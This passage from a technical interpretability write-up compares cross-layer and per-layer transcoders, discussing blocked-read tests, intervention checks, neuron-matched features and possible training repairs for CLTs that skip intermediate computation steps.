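Blocking the reads changes neither the carried feature, which no later layer writes, nor the joint feature, whose layers work independently. In the amplified case, layers 2 and 3 have nothing to amplify, so only layer 1's write remains. In the transformed case, v stays at 1.0, but w disappears because layer 3 can't read v.

The tests give different results for amplified copies. Comparing directions groups them with the joint copies, since every layer writes more of the same thing, while the blocked-read test groups them with the transformed feature, since the later writes depend on the earlier ones. Whether an amplified copy is redundant therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst can merge the three Copenhagen features without losing much when studying what the model represents, but needs to keep them separate to explain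 how the signal reached 2.25 or to predict what will happen if layer 2 fails.

The result is also a matter of degree. In the amplified case, 56% of the final signal (1.25 of 2.25) depends on later layers reading earlier writes. If each layer amplified the signal by only 5%, blocking a single read would change little, but ten such layers would multiply the signal by 1.63, and blocking all ten reads would remove 39% of the final total. It therefore makes sense to block all the reads together first, then one at a time to find which ones matter.

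Switching off a neuron in a later layer isn't enough to tell a redundant copy from a real step. In the joint case, removing one layer's write lowers the total from 2.0 to 1.5, which could change the answer even though no layer depends on another. A layer with active neurons but no active CLT features doesn't prove that a step was skipped either, though Lange and colleagues call it a particularly strong warning sign. A CLT that correctly merges the joint case also leaves layers 2 to 4 without Copenhagen features.

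### Where the blocked-read test can fail

This test is easy to run in the Boolean network because each intermediate result has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In a language model, the directions overlap, so removing everything along v would also remove part of other features. Subtracting only the recorded write is safer.

The experimenter also has to know v, and a dictionary may provide only a rough estimate. *Sparse Transformer* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.709 for a transcoder's output vectors. If the estimate has that similarity to v, removing the write's component along the estimate leaves 1 − 0.709², or about half, of the signal readable. The amplified total would then fall to about 1.56 instead of 1.0, and the later layers would look more independent than they are.

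If v is hidden only from a later MLP, an attention head can still read v and write it in another direction that the MLP can use, so a thorough test has to hide v from the attention heads too. Components that are normally inactive may also take over when a signal is missing, in which case the result would persist even though the model normally depends on the connection.

The opposite error can occur if the edit disrupts the MLP for unrelated reasons. Subtracting the write of an irrelevant feature of similar size is a useful control. If that does as much damage, the drop is weak evidence about v.

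No one appears to have published a blocked-read test on a disputed CLT edge in a language model.

### Trying unusual inputs

If a CLT has replaced a two-step computation with a shortcut, the shortcut and the original computation should give different results on inputs where one step happens without the other. For the Copenhagen example, these might be texts that mention the city but have nothing to do with countries. A layer-1 feature that writes both v and w would still write w, while layer 3 of the original model might not.

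This test has to use the replacement model without error nodes, because error nodes would make the two models match on every prompt and hide any difference between them.

When a CLT makes a wrong prediction, it may have skipped a step, or its dictionary may lack the right features. Ameisen and colleagues give an example of the second problem, in which a user asks for malware using scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Testing PLTs on the same inputs helps distinguish the two explanations. If the PLTs fail as badly as the CLT, sharing features across layers is probably not the cause.

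A correct prediction is even weaker evidence, because different procedures can give the same answers on every input. Unusual inputs are most useful for testing whether a known difference between two graphs matters in practice.

### Do interventions match the graph?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more broadly by intervening in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the activation of each later feature changed relative to its original value. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

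They also measured how much removing each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities. A feature's total influence predicted this change better than its direct edges alone, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This is good evidence that influence is a sensible basis for pruning.

The correlation is less informative about skipped steps. The researchers switched off a feature by using constrained patching over its own layer and the next two, which removes all of the feature's output to those layers, as modeled by the CLT. They point out that direct edges are nearly certain to pass this kind of test.

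Suppose layer 3 transforms v into w, but a CLT represents both with one layer-1 feature that writes v in layer 1 and w in layer 3. Patching layers 1 to 3 removes both writes, so any layer-4 feature that reads w becomes inactive, as the graph predicts. Removing only v and letting the model run also removes w, because layer 3 has nothing to transform. Removing the source therefore can't show whether w comes directly from the layer-1 feature or from a real step in layer 3. The two accounts predict different results only when v is hidden from layer 3 and everything else stays the same.

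In the perturbation tests from the previous section, Ameisen and colleagues added random directions or features' encoder vectors to the residual stream, or perturbed an earlier feature, with attention frozen in both the original and the local replacement model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even if the replacement model's changes were the best possible size, that similarity would leave an error of about 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error after one layer comes from differences in direction.

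The errors then compound over the following layers. The predicted direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, and its predicted size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Frozen normalisation is one suspected cause. In the original model, a larger residual vector is divided by a larger number, which limits the effect of the perturbation, but the local replacement model keeps the old divisor. Predictions are therefore much more reliable for effects a few layers later than for effects many layers later, so they give little reason to trust a CLT edge that crosses half the model.

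### The model's own neurons as a reference

The original neurons are a third point of comparison when a CLT and a set of PLTs disagree. A sparsified MLP typically keeps around 50 or 60 of them active per token in each layer. Each neuron reads and writes in a single layer, so it can't represent computation that happens in a later layer.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) searched 13 open per-layer transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. These neuron features account for more than half of all feature activations in many late layers but are rare in early ones. In one case study, removing the contributions of transcoder features that match known arithmetic neurons lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so some neuron features do affect the model's answers.

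The paper also compared Jacobians, matrices that give the change in each of a layer's outputs for a small change in each input. A Jacobian therefore reflects what a layer responds to as well as what it produces. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian equally well, while the other features reached only about 0.05. Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point. They made up 7,600 of the 9,800 features that reappeared in the smallest dictionary and 10,500 of the 22,000 that reappeared in the largest, which had a million features.

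If each copy of a feature in a PLT graph matches a neuron, the layers probably do write the feature repeatedly. The researcher can then use the model's own weights, rather than a trained dictionary, to estimate whether one neuron feeds the next.

The evidence on CLTs is preliminary. In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on writing to later layers were less similar to any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. The paper takes this as a sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But one would expect this correlation from legitimate merging as well as from shortcuts, because a feature that several layers compute jointly, using neurons that also serve other purposes, shouldn't closely match any single neuron either.

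Neurons are also a poor reference for very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's top example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's top example almost never did. Early features for particular words, such as "Copenhagen", may well have no matching neuron, so the lack of one isn't evidence that a copy is artificial.

### Changing how CLTs are trained

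Lange and colleagues consider separate decoder penalties the most promising repair to try first. Adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of taking their joint norm, should remove the discount for writing to many layers. But the total still passes through the tanh function, which levels off. For 16 writes of length 1, with an activation of 1 and λ = 1, the penalties are:

| | c = 1 | c = 0.1 |
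|---|---|---|
| One feature, joint norm | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| One feature, summed lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 16 separate features | 12.19 | 1.59 |

With c = 1, using summed lengths makes almost no difference. This may be why one practitioner who tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Summed lengths also produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made c harder to set. The trial was informal, reported in a comment without figures, and didn't test whether the CLTs skipped fewer steps.

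Applying the tanh to each layer separately would remove the discount, but it would also remove the reason for merging copies. In the amplified case, one shared feature would then have a penalty of 1.86, the same as three separate features. A penalty on decoder lengths doesn't distinguish a copy from a real step, so adjusting it can only increase or decrease the incentive for both kinds of merging together.

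The repair also doesn't apply to CLTs that use TopK, because they have no such penalty. In Cross-Layer TopK, ranking features by summed lengths instead of the joint norm would further favour those that write to many layers.

Another proposal is to penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers. Zhuo and colleagues tested a stricter constraint, Per-Layer TopK, which fixes the number in every layer. It had a lower replacement score than the version with a shared budget, but they didn't test whether it preserved more of the model's intermediate steps. A fixed budget could also force a layer that does little to use unnecessary features, a risk that Lange and colleagues mention.

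Limiting how many layers a feature can write to is simpler. In an 80-layer model, an ordinary CLT has 3,240 decoder matrices, while one whose features each write to only five layers has about 400. This limit would rule out the longest shortcuts, and training would take much less compute. It wouldn't help in the transformed case, where the skipped step is only two layers from the source, and a feature that really persists through 20 layers would need at least four copies.

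*Chessformer* (2026) trained a CLT on only two adjacent layers of a chess model, but did so because compute was limited and those layers seemed the most interpretable. It therefore doesn't test this repair.

### Rewarding the right internal response

A more direct approach is to train the dictionary to match what happens inside the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders that, together with a base model's MLPs, reproduce a target model. The loss compares the final predictions and internal states of this combined model with those of the target. A bridging loss also feeds states from one model through the remaining layers of the other and penalises any change in the predictions.

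This should catch errors in the states that matter for the output. But it wouldn't have fixed the CLT for the Boolean network, which already matched every internal state on all 16 inputs. Feeding identical states into the other model changes nothing, so the loss has to compare how the two models respond when something changes.

Olah tried this with Jacobian matching, which penalises the squared difference between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Take the absolute-value network from the previous section at the repeated example, where the first three inputs are all 1. In the real network, each of these outputs depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian for the three is

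1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

The memorised feature ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) gives the same outputs, but each one depends on all three inputs:

1 1 1
1 1 1
1 1 1

The reconstruction error is zero, but the Jacobian error is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take an enormous amount of compute, but researchers can estimate the difference by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. In Olah's experiment, the extra loss removed the memorised feature, though the ordinary features remained slightly misaligned.

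Olah warns that a transcoder could artificially lower this loss with features that have large weights but are barely active. He also doesn't think a transcoder should match the real Jacobian perfectly, because superposition adds small effects to it that aren't worth reproducing.

Jacobian matching raises a further difficulty for a CLT. If a layer-1 feature reconstructs what layer 3 writes, changing layer 3's input has no effect on that reconstruction, so the CLT's Jacobian for the write is zero, while the real MLP's isn't. Jacobian matching would penalise this mismatch in the transformed case, as it should, but also in the amplified and joint cases, because the later MLPs respond to their own inputs there too. Applied strictly at every layer, it would bring back the copies that the CLT was meant to remove.

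Starting training from the model's neurons also keeps dictionaries close to the model, and it takes less compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* set each feature's initial encoder vector to a neuron's input direction, plus a little noise. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. The paper tested this on a per-layer transcoder. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature that starts as a neuron could still learn to write to later layers.

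No controlled trial appears to have measured whether any of these repairs makes a CLT skip fewer steps. Networks with known circuits would be the natural place to start, since a researcher could count the missing steps directly.

### Using both kinds of graph

For now, a researcher can use a CLT graph for an overview and a PLT graph to check its most important edges, which are those that cross many layers and carry a large share of the influence on the answer. This requires both kinds of dictionary for the same model, which already exist for Gemma-2-2B.

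For each such edge, the PLT graph for the same prompt shows which features are active in the layers between the source and the target. If the only features on the connecting paths are copies of the source, with similar directions and similar activations across many texts, the CLT edge is a reasonable summary of what the model represents. A claim about how the signal grew would still need a blocked-read test.

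A different feature on the path may be a skipped step. Before testing it, the researcher can check whether it matches a neuron or reappears in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) trained from another initialization. A feature that does neither is more likely to be an artefact.

In the Copenhagen graph, the Denmark features between the earlier and later Copenhagen features are an obvious candidate. The experiment would hide the Denmark features' writes from the later MLPs, leave the earlier Copenhagen features alone, and check whether the later Copenhagen writes become weaker. Only the PLT graph predicts that they will. Repeating this on other capital-city analogies would help rule out an effect specific to one prompt.

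Sometimes the PLT graph has a large error node where the intermediate feature should be. The check is then inconclusive, because the missing contribution could be another copy of Copenhagen, a step through Denmark or something neither dictionary has learned.
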